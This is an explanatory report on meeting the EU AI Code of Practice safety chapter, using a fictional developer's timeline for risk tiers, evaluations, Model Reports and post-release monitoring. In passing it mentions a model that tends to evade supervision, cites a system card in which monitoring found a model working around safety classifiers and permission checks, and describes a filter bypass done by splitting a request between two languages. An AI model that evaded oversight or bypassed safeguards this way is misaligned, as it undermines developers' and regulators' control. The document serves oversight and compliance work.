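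In February the fictional model solves half of the challenges that take an expert five hours. Taken literally, that result puts it in tier 1. But the company must apply a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. The company's previous model scored 40 minutes before release, and outside researchers later got it to an hour. To allow for a similar error and some later improvement, the company treats a tier as reached once a model gets halfway to its threshold. For tier 2 the halfway point is four hours, so the fictional model needs tier 2 safeguards.

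The outcome depends on the margin, which the chapter only requires to be "appropriate". With a margin of 25%, the line would be at six hours and the model would stay in tier 1. A company that chose its margin after seeing the score could pick the outcome it preferred, so it is better to fix the margin in the Framework, together with the tiers. A company can still change the Framework later, but it has to record how and why.

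The company must also judge the overall risk, because risks that look acceptable separately may be unacceptable when combined. A model with moderate hacking ability and a moderate tendency to evade supervision could be more dangerous than one would expect from either score alone.

### Proceeding, mitigating and starting again

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are judged acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes this as a go/no-go decision. The company makes this decision, and the chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a release.

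If the risks are not acceptable, or will foreseeably soon not be, the company must fix the problem before proceeding. It must:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
2. put further safeguards in place;
3. identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

The word "soon" closes a potential loophole. If the fictional developer planned to double the model's computing time per question in April and expected this to move the model into tier 3, it could not rely on a favourable judgement that would be valid only in March.

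Measure 4.2 is harder to apply during development, because the chapter does not require a full assessment before training starts. The most workable reading is that a company should make a provisional judgement from its earlier models and trigger-point tests, then revise it as results come in. The text does not say this explicitly, so a company could continue training for some time while relying on a judgement it has barely examined.

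Safeguards must withstand attack and suit the way the company releases the model. A filter can protect a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it does little for one whose weights anyone can download, because the user can remove it. Other options in the chapter include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first.

Anthropic took the last of these approaches with Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time to prepare. The article presents this as the kind of mitigation that the EU rules suggest. The restriction does not show whether Anthropic's assessment met the code's standards, since a company can choose the right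 kind of safeguard after poor testing.

The fictional developer finds that its filter lets through 2% of harmful requests. It judges the cyber risk unacceptable and decides to suspend an account after five blocked attempts. This lowers the chance that an attacker succeeds with one account to about 10%, again assuming independent attempts. The developer also limits the model's strongest hacking functions to vetted security teams.

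The developer then has to return to the first step, because new safeguards can change the risks. Criminals might now steal a vetted user's login or open hundreds of ordinary accounts, which the original scenarios didn't include. The developer adds both possibilities, tests its account checks, and applies its criteria again. The release can go ahead only if this second judgement is favourable.

### Fitting the work in before release

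Samwald and colleagues suggest 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. This has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results. A company might justify less time for repeating a familiar test, and need much more for a study with human participants. External evaluators must also have adequate time, but teams can examine different risks in parallel.

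In the earlier illustration, pre-training ended on 15 January 2027. The table shows what follows if post-training takes two weeks, and what a second full round of evaluation would add. It ignores public holidays.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 4–29 January | Public call for external evaluators, open for 20 business days |
| 18–29 January | Post-training |
| 1–26 February | Internal and external evaluations, 20 business days |
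| 1 March | Planned release |
| 1–12 March | New safeguards, if the company finds a risk unacceptable |
| 15 March–9 April | Second round of evaluations, 20 business days |
| 12 April | Earliest release after a second round |

The first round ends on the last working day before release. This schedule leaves no time to choose evaluators after the call closes or to discuss the results before deciding. One unfavourable judgement delays the release by six weeks, so everyone involved would be under pressure to avoid one. A sensible developer would open the call in November and plan for two rounds from the start.

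The public has little way to check whether signatories allow enough time. A company must tell the AI Office what access and resources its evaluators had, but a public summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The Commission appears to treat timing as a matter for guidance. In October 2026, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had mentioned guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time this takes.

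### Reusing earlier work

Developers may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, which can shorten a full assessment. Suppose the fictional developer ran a full assessment in December after a worrying test result. Its interviews with security experts and its review of past attacks would probably still be valid in February, but its capability scores would not, because the model had since finished pre-training and gone through post-training.

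The same principle shortens a second round of assessment. If the developer has changed only its account checks, it may be able to keep its findings on chemical weapons and concentrate on cyber offence. But if it has retrained the model to refuse more requests, the model's behaviour could have changed elsewhere too, and the developer would need a reason to assume it had not. The developer can soundly reuse earlier findings as long as it asks what has changed since each result, instead of how old the result is.

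### When a model is no riskier than an earlier one

The larger saving is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk. A model can serve as the reference only if:

- it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report;
- the company knows enough about how it works, what it can do and what safeguards it has;
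- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model released before 10 July 2025 can be a reference without ever having had a full assessment under the code. The second condition usually favours a company's own models, since companies rarely have such knowledge of a competitor's.

The new model must also meet three conditions. The company must not foresee a materially different scenario for the risk. The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also know of no difference between the two models, including in tools and safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially. It has to leave a margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

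A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrated the route with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. He said that a company that shows Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards will have very little left to do for them. That is broadly the purpose of the rule, though the company must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks for each model. The clearest reduction in work before release is that the company does not need external evaluators for the risk in question. Several duties after release also become lighter.

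A model cannot qualify for this status on benchmark results alone. For example, the fictional developer might train a second model later in 2027 that matches the first on every benchmark but can also run commands on a computer connected to the internet, which the first cannot.

| Risk | What the new tool changes | Can the company use the shorter route? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model could carry out an attack instead of only advising on it | No |
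| Loss of control | The model could act on other systems or copy files out | No, unless strong isolation rules this out |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model could find information and run scientific software | Only if the company can show that this adds little |
| Harmful manipulation | The model could run many accounts at once | Only if the tool cannot be used to post or send messages |

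For cyber offence, the model fails the first condition because there is a new scenario, and the third because a known difference makes harm more likely. It may also fail the second, because the benchmarks have to meet the chapter's evaluation standards, which call for tools like those the model will have in use. If the developer ran the benchmarks without the new tool, the equal scores are not evidence about the product it is about to sell. Adding a simple calculator instead would not have caused these failures.

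A reference model can lose its status, for example if a serious incident casts doubt on its safety. The company that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. That is a long time to keep a model on the market based on a comparison that is no longer valid, although Measure 4.2 still applies if the company has reason to think its own model's risks are unacceptable.

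### When competitors take greater risks

Some companies also assess marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, such as a world without AI or one with the models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that the safety frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use competitors' models as a baseline. Measuring marginal risk is often reasonable. For example, a new model that finds software flaws may help attackers very little if anyone can already download a tool that finds the same ones.

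It is more questionable for a company to lower its own standards because a competitor has released something dangerous. The AI Office discussed clauses that allow this at a Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, they apply when a provider considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the clauses more broadly, as covering a change in the provider's approach to safety. In both accounts, the AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

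Digital Magazin, which dates the office's report on the meeting to 3 August, refers to strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It says a company would have to document which competing model it used for comparison and which checks it still carried out. Neither of CADE's accounts mentions this, so it may be the magazine's own interpretation. The magazine also says the office has not yet presented a final method.

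The chapter contains no exception for competition. Under Measure 4.2, risks are either acceptable or not, so a company can use a marginal-risk clause only as part of its criteria for deciding which they are. It would have to justify how the clause keeps risk acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness does not justify that. Small increases also compound. If five companies in turn each release a model that is 10% riskier than the last, each can call its own increase minor, but the fifth model is about 61% riskier than the starting point. Comparing each model only with the one before it would hide that total increase, so the baseline would have to stay fixed to reveal it.

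### Who in the company is responsible

A company under pressure to release needs someone with the authority to object. Commitment 8 therefore requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues also describe an arrangement that, where it is appropriate to the model's risks, creates a presumption that a company has met this requirement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Role in the fictional cyber assessment |
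|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Questions whether the process is working |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development | Manage the risk and the safeguards |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those businesses | Conducts the risk assessment |
| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit | Reports to the board on whether the process is adequate |

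The separation in the third row is the most useful part. The head of product at the fictional developer has promised customers a release on 1 March. If the same person also ran the assessment, they might start to see a 25% safety margin as more reasonable than a 50% one. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, analyses how companies should interpret Commitment 8, drawing on the legal text and on practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on the allocation of responsibilities, which it describes as the part most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it. It also sets out priorities for the commitment's other two parts.

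Those two parts matter because a job title achieves little by itself. The company's management bodies must ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing capacity. The company must also promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions and do not suffer for reporting risks to the authorities. Even so, the chapter does not give the chief risk officer or the auditor a veto. The company must describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed, so the AI Office can at least ask what happened to their objections.

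### Companies as judges of their own models

The main objection to this procedure is that the company sets the tiers, chooses the margin, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. There is evidence that companies do not bind themselves very strictly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers and found vague commitments that made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to establish afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54%, three times the median. The low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, but the comparison suggests that many companies could do much better without developing new practices.

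The code limits companies' choices. They cannot drop any of the four named risks, their tiers must be measurable, and external evaluators usually test the model as well. The AI Office sees the unredacted Framework, can compare it with the results, and can investigate. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, covered independent external evaluations among other subjects. If the answers are insufficient, the office may evaluate a model itself.

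This power partly addresses a criticism from May 2026, when The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described European regulators as dependent on companies volunteering access. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without obtaining access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August, but a legal right to evaluate a model is useful only if the office has the staff and equipment to do so.

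These checks work better against careless testing than against lenient criteria. An outside evaluator can discover that the fictional model solves seven-hour challenges instead of five-hour ones, but can't prove that tier 2 should begin at four hours instead of eight, because that depends partly on how much risk society should bear. There is a case for letting companies propose criteria first, since no regulator yet has a well-tested scale to impose, but outsiders should also be able to compare the proposals. If signatories published their thresholds and margins, without the test questions, outside researchers could see which company had set the most lenient ones and ask it why.

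## Delivering the Model Report on time

Once a company has judged its model's risks acceptable, it must explain that judgement to the AI Office in a Model Report. The office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market (1 March 2027 for the fictional model). Part of the report describes how the company decided to release the model, so the company can't finish the report before making that decision.

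### What the report must contain

The company can write much of the report in advance, including the descriptions of how the model works, how it was trained and which requests it should refuse. Other parts depend on work that ends shortly before release, or affect what the company must do afterwards.

The central part of the Model Report is the justification for proceeding, which Samwald and colleagues require to include details of the safety margins. The fictional developer would have to explain why it applies tier 2 safeguards to a model that solves five-hour hacking challenges, and why those safeguards are enough. It would also have to say whether governments or other outsiders influenced the decision, and what role the external evaluators' findings played.

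The company must then list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The fictional developer might name two. The first is that someone gets the model to solve half of the challenges that take an expert 20 hours, which is halfway to tier 3. The second is that attackers get more than 5% of harmful requests past the filter. If either happens, the company has to update the report. A condition such as "if circumstances change materially" would be much less useful, because it would be hard to tell when it had been met.

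Another part of the report covers the next six months, in this case until about 1 September. The company describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model further, how later versions may differ and which new safeguards it plans. If the fictional developer intends to double the model's computing time per question in April, it should mention that here. The AI Office would then know in March that the assessment may soon be out of date.

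The company must also supply any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publication, and the company does not have to endorse their findings. If it used no external evaluators, it must show that one of the two exceptions applied. Because only available reports are required, the company does not have to wait for an unfinished one. An evaluator who finishes testing on 26 February is unlikely to have written a report by 1 March, so the office may read the company's account of the external tests before the evaluator's. A company can avoid this by agreeing a date for the evaluator's report in the contract.

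The last of these parts covers material changes to the risk landscape, meaning discoveries that matter beyond this one model. Examples include a more efficient architecture, a method that makes it easier to spread training over many sites, and a change that makes the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. If one company has found a cheaper way to train powerful models, others may soon find it too, and the office may have less time to prepare than it thought. This is also the kind of information a company would least like a competitor to see.

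The company must support the report's arguments with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With 12 evaluations, the fictional developer would send at least 60 samples, and the AI Office could ask for more. Because the samples are random, the company cannot send only those that make the model look safe.

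### The deadline and the permitted delay

A company can deliver the report through a public link or a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. It may redact only what national security laws require. It can deliver the report on the day of release, even a few minutes before customers get access.

A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days after the original due date if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. For the fictional model, the final date would be Monday 22 March. The Future of Life Institute's overview of the code calls this a "15-day extension", which a reader could take to mean 16 March. That mistake would only make the report early, but counting the 15 days from the interim report could make it late.

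The interim report must contain the full justification for proceeding, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and the material changes to the risk landscape. It can leave out the evaluation results, the samples, the external reports, the description of the safeguards and the plans for the next six months. The main weakness of this arrangement is that, for three weeks, the office could have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it, while customers are already using the model.

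The company must still complete the assessment before release, even if it delays the report. It is less clear how much of the report may remain unwritten at that point. The more sensible reading is that the delay gives the company time to write up, check and approve a report on work it has already done. However, under Commitment 7 a signatory creates the report before placing the model on the market, and the later measure only lets it delay *providing* the report. On a strict reading, the company would have a finished report on 1 March and could hold on to it for three weeks, which would serve little purpose.

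The code also doesn't define "without delay" as a specific length of time. Since the interim report takes the place of one that was due at release, a cautious company would send it by the release date.

The good-faith condition is harder to plan for, because there is no set procedure for asking the office and no time limit for its answer. The leniency that the European Commission promised for the first year will have expired, so the fictional developer would have to earn the office's trust, for example by warning it in February, explaining the problem and giving a delivery date. If the developer launched first and the office then rejected its explanation, the report would have been late since 1 March.

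### Working back from 1 March

The table compares the tightest schedule with one that leaves time for a decision. Both ignore public holidays and assume, as before, that post-training ends on 29 January.

| Step | Tightest schedule | Schedule with time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Public call for external evaluators | 4–29 January | 7 December–1 January |
| Choosing evaluators and agreeing contracts | No working day | 4–15 January |
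| Designing and debugging tests | Part of 1–26 February | 18–29 January, on unfinished versions |
| Testing the finished model and analysing results | Part of 1–26 February | 1–12 February |
| Discussing the results and deciding whether the risks are acceptable | No working day | 15–19 February |
| Completing and approving the report | No working day | 22–26 February |
| Release, with the full or interim report | 1 March | 1 March |
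| Full report, if the delay applies | 22 March | 22 March |

On the tightest schedule, the company would have to make its decision and write its justification over the weekend before release. The permitted delay would not give it more time for this, because the interim report must contain the justification and describe how the company reached its decision.

Not everything can start four weeks earlier, because the finished model does not exist before 29 January. The second schedule therefore splits the suggested 20 business days in two. Evaluators design and debug the tests on an unfinished version, then have ten business days with the finished model. This is probably enough for automated hacking exercises but would be too short for a large study with human participants.

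Even this schedule leaves no room for a second full round of evaluation.

### A deadline for delivery, without a licence

Under the code, the AI Office does not have to approve the report, or even read it, before the developer releases the model, and there is no waiting period between delivery and release. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to apply to an authority and could not sell the model until the authority agreed.

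Submitting the report also does not give the company an approval it can rely on later. If the office receives the report on 1 March and does not reply, that does not mean it has found the risks acceptable. The office can still ask questions or investigate months later, when many customers may depend on the model.

There is a good case for giving the office more time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, welcomed the March 2025 draft's plan to share information before deployment, and said that a more robust version would make it more likely that risks are found and managed in time. Suppose the office notices in its first week with the fictional report that the developer has overlooked a route to harm. The developer can restrict access if the model runs only on its own servers, although some damage may already have occurred. If it has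 published the weights, it cannot retrieve the copies that people have downloaded.

The first argument against a licence is legal. The European Commission says the code helps providers meet their existing obligations and does not create or extend any. Article 55 of the Act does not require the AI Office's approval before a release, so a code that required it would be hard to describe as mere guidance on that article.

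The AI Office's capacity is the next problem. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs praised the office's staff but said that they were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. If 15 companies each released four models a year, the office would receive 60 full reports, or more than one a week. Without enough specialists, it would either hold up releases or approve reports that it had not examined properly. Such approvals might be worse than none at all, because companies could use them to defend themselves.

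Delay also has drawbacks for users. Google warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe, and listed "steps that slow approvals" and the exposure of trade secrets among its concerns. A waiting period would slow approvals further, and could keep people using an older model when a safer one was ready. The concern about trade secrets is less persuasive here, because Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to treat the reports as confidential.

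These objections are strong against a licence but weaker against an earlier delivery date. The code already requires companies to confirm their Frameworks at least two weeks before release, so a similar rule for Model Reports would hardly have been new. The fictional developer would have had to deliver its report by 15 February, and could still have released the model on 1 March without an answer. The rule would have added two weeks between the end of testing and release. That delay seems reasonable, at least for models with downloadable weights, where a mistake is permanent.

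The code's first draft would have required companies to report their models two weeks before training began, according to The Decoder. For the fictional model, whose pre-training starts on 16 November 2026, that would have been 2 November, when the developer notifies the Commission anyway. But a notification at that stage could include little information about the risks of a model that did not yet exist, so it would not have replaced an early look at the Model Report.

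A company can still choose to give the AI Office that early look. It has to state in its Framework whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and it could include a period for comments from the AI Office. The fictional developer might send a draft on 15 February and promise to consider any comments that arrive within a week, though it would remain responsible for the decision.

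### The report, the public summary and the system card

The Model Report is confidential, so customers and researchers depend on what the company chooses or has to publish. The report is easy to confuse with two kinds of public document, the summary described in Measure 10.2 of the chapter and the system card that many companies publish with a new model.

| | Model Report | Public summary | System card |
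|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office | Anyone | Anyone |
| Does the chapter require it? | Yes | Only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No |
| Deadline | Market placement, or up to 15 business days later | None | None in the chapter |
| What the company may leave out | Only what national security laws require | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | The chapter sets no rule |

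When a summary is necessary, it must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A company does not have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model. For other models, the company itself first decides whether it needs to publish one, and it can easily conclude that the AI Office already knows enough.

That conclusion would be hard to defend in some cases. Suppose a hospital supplier builds software on the fictional model and does not know that the filter against hacking requests works only on the developer's own servers. The supplier might run the model elsewhere under a special licence and lose that protection. A short public description of the filter and its limits could prevent this, but telling the AI Office would not.

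Even when a summary is necessary, it has no deadline, so it might appear long after customers have chosen the model. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, has asked for future versions of the code to give more detail on when companies should publish summaries and what these should contain. The natural default would be to publish the summary on the day the model is released, because the company will have just written the full report and customers need the information most when they are deciding how to use the model.

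Model Reports should contain more than system cards, which companies write for the public. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* described Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies give to the AI Office, which is roughly right, since both usually contain test results and a description of the safeguards. But a Model Report should also include the company's development plans, its security measures against theft and any discovery that would help competitors, all of which the company has good reason not to publish.

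Companies can reuse the system card as part of the Model Report and add the confidential material, which is more practical than publishing one document that serves as both. The AI Office accepts a public link, so a single document could work in theory, but it would have to contain everything in Measures 7.1 to 7.5, and few companies would want to publish all of that. The chapter also lets companies refer to information they have already given the office instead of repeating it.

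### How delivery goes wrong

Suppose the fictional developer releases its model on 1 March, but the board committee that must approve the report does not meet until Thursday 4 March. The developer sends the report on 11 March, believing it has five business days after approval. That rule applies only to Frameworks and to updates of Model Reports. A first Model Report is due at release, so this one is eight business days late unless the developer has met the conditions for the permitted delay.

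The developer could have sent the unapproved draft on 1 March. The rule on first reports does not use the word "confirmed", so the developer might argue that a draft was enough. The argument is weak, because the committee could still change the justification or reject it, and the office would not know whether it was reading the company's final position. Sending the draft would still have been better than sending nothing, and might have helped show good faith. The simplest solution is to move the meeting to February and make release conditional on the committee's approval.

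A second developer might send the AI Office only a link to its system card on release day. That would use a permitted channel and meet the deadline, but the card would probably lack the conditions under which the justification fails, the plans for the next six months and the account of how the company decided. The card also wouldn't automatically count as an interim report, which has to contain the full justification and any relevant changes to the risk landscape. Someone should check the card against each item in the chapter before release and add what is missing.

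A report can also arrive on time but describe a different version of the model from the one released. If engineers add another round of post-training on 25 February to fix a fault, test results from earlier in the month may no longer apply to the version that customers receive. The company would have to show that the change makes no relevant difference, or repeat the affected tests. It can reduce this risk by requiring the people responsible for the assessment to approve any change to the model after final testing begins.

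The report may also be due sooner than the company expects. If a business customer puts the fictional model on the EU market on 15 February, the report is due that day, even though the developer's own launch is two weeks away. A limited preview for selected customers might have the same effect if it counts as placing the model on the market. The person in charge of the report therefore needs to know about all planned access in the EU, including any that the sales team does not call a launch.

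## After release: monitoring, new assessments and report updates

A Model Report begins to go out of date once customers start using the model. Measure 3.5 of the chapter therefore requires companies to carry out post-market monitoring from the day they place a model on the market until they stop offering it. The findings can lead to a new assessment, an updated report or a revised Framework, each with its own deadline.

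### What a company must watch

Companies must monitor a released model to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must also use "best efforts" to gather information for their forecasts of the next risk tier. The code requires information about what the model can do, what it tends to do, what tools it has and what effects it causes. A company that builds the model into its own products must monitor it there too.

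The chapter lists eleven example methods, which companies must take into account but need not all use. They include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, searching forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. If a model runs only on the company's servers, the company can also monitor its hidden chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the model and has no logs of how other people run it, so it has the least information about such models.

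Real use can reveal behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, whereas a million real uses would contain about 100 cases, though the monitoring would still have to recognise them.

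According to CADE, the AI Office presented how analysing use after deployment can support monitoring and contribute to risk assessments at the Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026. Both of CADE's reports on the meeting describe such information as a complement to tests before release.

Measure 3.5 has required monitoring since the code appeared, so a company that tests only once would never have met the Commission's expectations. Digital Magazin concludes that such a company no longer meets them, but the meeting seems to have recommended a method without adding a duty. The recommendation could still affect what counts as "appropriate" monitoring, since a company that holds usage data and never looks at it would now find that harder to defend.

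### Access for outside evaluators

Companies must also give independent external evaluators free access to the model after release, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. The access covers:

- the most capable versions on the market with regard to that risk;
- the chains of thought of those versions, if available;
- the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards.

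A company can give evaluators access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it may set stricter criteria and security for the least protected model versions. The number of evaluators must be "adequate", but the chapter gives no figure.

The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. It may not train the model on their tests without permission. Such training could teach the model to pass the tests without making it safer. The company may not take legal or technical action against evaluators in retaliation for testing the model or publishing what they find.

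This protection has conditions. For example, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication until at most 30 business days after the company learns of a finding. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Publishing a working method for getting round a safeguard could easily increase the risk in this way, so the limit is more help to evaluators publishing general criticism than to those publishing attacks.

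### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has become materially weaker. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for example through new tools.
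- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- There has been a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

In each case, the company must carry out a new full assessment, though it may reuse any part that is still appropriate. The updated report must include a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

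The deadline for updating the report depends on what prompted the update. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete both the assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If it discovers a problem, it should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. This distinction makes sense because a company can't schedule the discovery of a problem the way it schedules a release.

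There is also a regular deadline. If a model is among the company's most capable ones on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It need not do so if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report or update;
- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified systemic risk.

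The first exception does not include the word "materially", so on a literal reading even a small improvement rules it out. Few models that a company keeps adjusting would qualify.

The second exception lets companies skip reassessing a model if they are about to release a more capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and Anthropic released the more capable Fable 5 twelve days later. If a six-month update for an older model had fallen due on 28 May, Anthropic could have skipped it. But relying on this exception is risky, because the update becomes overdue if the new model is delayed by a few weeks.

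A company has five business days after confirming an update to give the AI Office access to it. Unlike a first report, an update may therefore reach the office after the change has reached customers. The company can also use the 15-business-day delay for an update, under the same conditions as for a first report.

### How serious incidents feed back

When a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report.

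The company can send this first report before it fully understands what happened. Until it has resolved the incident, it must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days of the resolution. Under a recital, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less legal reason to delay.

The company must also take what it learns into account in its risk assessment. An incident can require the company to update its Model Report. If the incident suggests that the risks of one of the company's models are unacceptable, it can also require an early review of the Framework. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but they can require the same update and review. So can an incident involving a competitor's similar model, even if the company learns of it from the press.

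### The fictional model after release

In June 2027 the fictional developer wants to let its model browse the web and fill in forms. Measure 7.6 lists access to additional tools as an example of a material change. The European Commission also states that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk, so the developer would have trouble treating this as a minor change.

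The developer tests the model with the browser before offering it to customers. With the browser, the model solves nine-hour hacking challenges half of the time, up from five-hour challenges without it. This is still below the 20 hours at which the developer's original justification would fail. The tier 2 safeguards are still appropriate, but the developer must check that its filter also catches harmful instructions hidden in web pages. The filter passes, and the developer confirms the update on 11 June and adds the browser on 14 June.

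On 12 July an external evaluator reports that splitting a request between two languages gets 12% of harmful requests past the filter, compared with 2% before. An attacker who can make five attempts before losing an account now has about a 47% chance of success instead of 10%, again assuming that attempts are independent. Under the Model Report, the justification would fail if 5% of harmful requests got through, so the report clearly needs an update.

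| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May–4 June 2027 | Evaluators test the model with the browser |
| 11 June | Developer confirms the updated report |
| 14 June | Browser reaches customers |
| 18 June | Last day to give the AI Office the update |
| 12 July | Evaluator reports the way round the filter |
| 14 July | Developer introduces a stricter filter |
| 19 July–13 August | Evaluators test the new filter under attack |
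| 20 August | Developer confirms a second update |
| 27 August | Last day to give the AI Office the second update |
| 1 September | Six-month update due, counting from release |
| 1 March 2028 | Framework assessment due |

The stricter filter is a deliberate change too, but the discovery of the weakness is better read as the trigger for the update, so the developer can fix the filter at once and complete the assessment afterwards. One of the chapter's recitals supports this reading by calling for every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A literal reading would require a completed assessment before the fix, and attackers could use the old weakness for another month. If the fix itself created a new risk, the developer would have to assess that risk before release.

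If criminals had already used the method to break into a company's network, the developer would also have had to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It would still have had to update its Model Report.

The August update also meets the 1 September deadline, because it has to bring the entire report up to date. Without the July discovery, the next deadline would have been less clear, because the chapter does not state when the six months start. "At least every six months" most naturally sets a maximum gap between reports, so the June update would have moved the deadline to December. A cautious developer would still keep to 1 September unless the AI Office agreed to the later date.

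Measure 1.3 requires a Framework assessment every 12 months from the date the company places the model on the market, so the fictional developer's is due by 1 March 2028. The developer must check whether its procedures suit how it develops and offers its models now, and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. It must also record any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. If it had skipped a trigger-point test in December, for example, it would have to explain why and plan how to prevent a repeat.

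The assessment is due earlier if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. One of the chapter's examples is a safeguard that has become materially less effective, like the filter in July. The developer should at least review in July why its earlier tests missed the method, though it could fairly argue that its Framework worked, since monitoring found the weakness and a condition set in advance led to the update.

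If the review leads to changes, the developer must update the Framework without undue delay. The AI Office gets the new version, but the chapter does not require the developer to send the assessment itself. The office may therefore learn about a skipped test only if it asks.

### Anthropic's releases from June to September 2026

The fictional developer makes one clearly defined change at a time, whereas real companies release new models and versions in quick succession. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The analysis below assumes that each reached the EU market on its release date.

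A provider needs to write a new Model Report for a new model, but at most needs to update the existing report when it releases a new version of the same model. Since the European Commission treats all stages of a model's development as one model, whether a release counts as a new model depends mainly on whether it comes from a new pre-training run or from further training of an existing model, regardless of its brand name or version number.

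| Release | Most likely duty | What public information cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | New report | Whether Anthropic covered Mythos 5 in the same report |
| Opus 5 | New report, perhaps with lighter duties for some risks | Whether it had its own pre-training run, and which risks Anthropic treated as no greater than Fable 5's |
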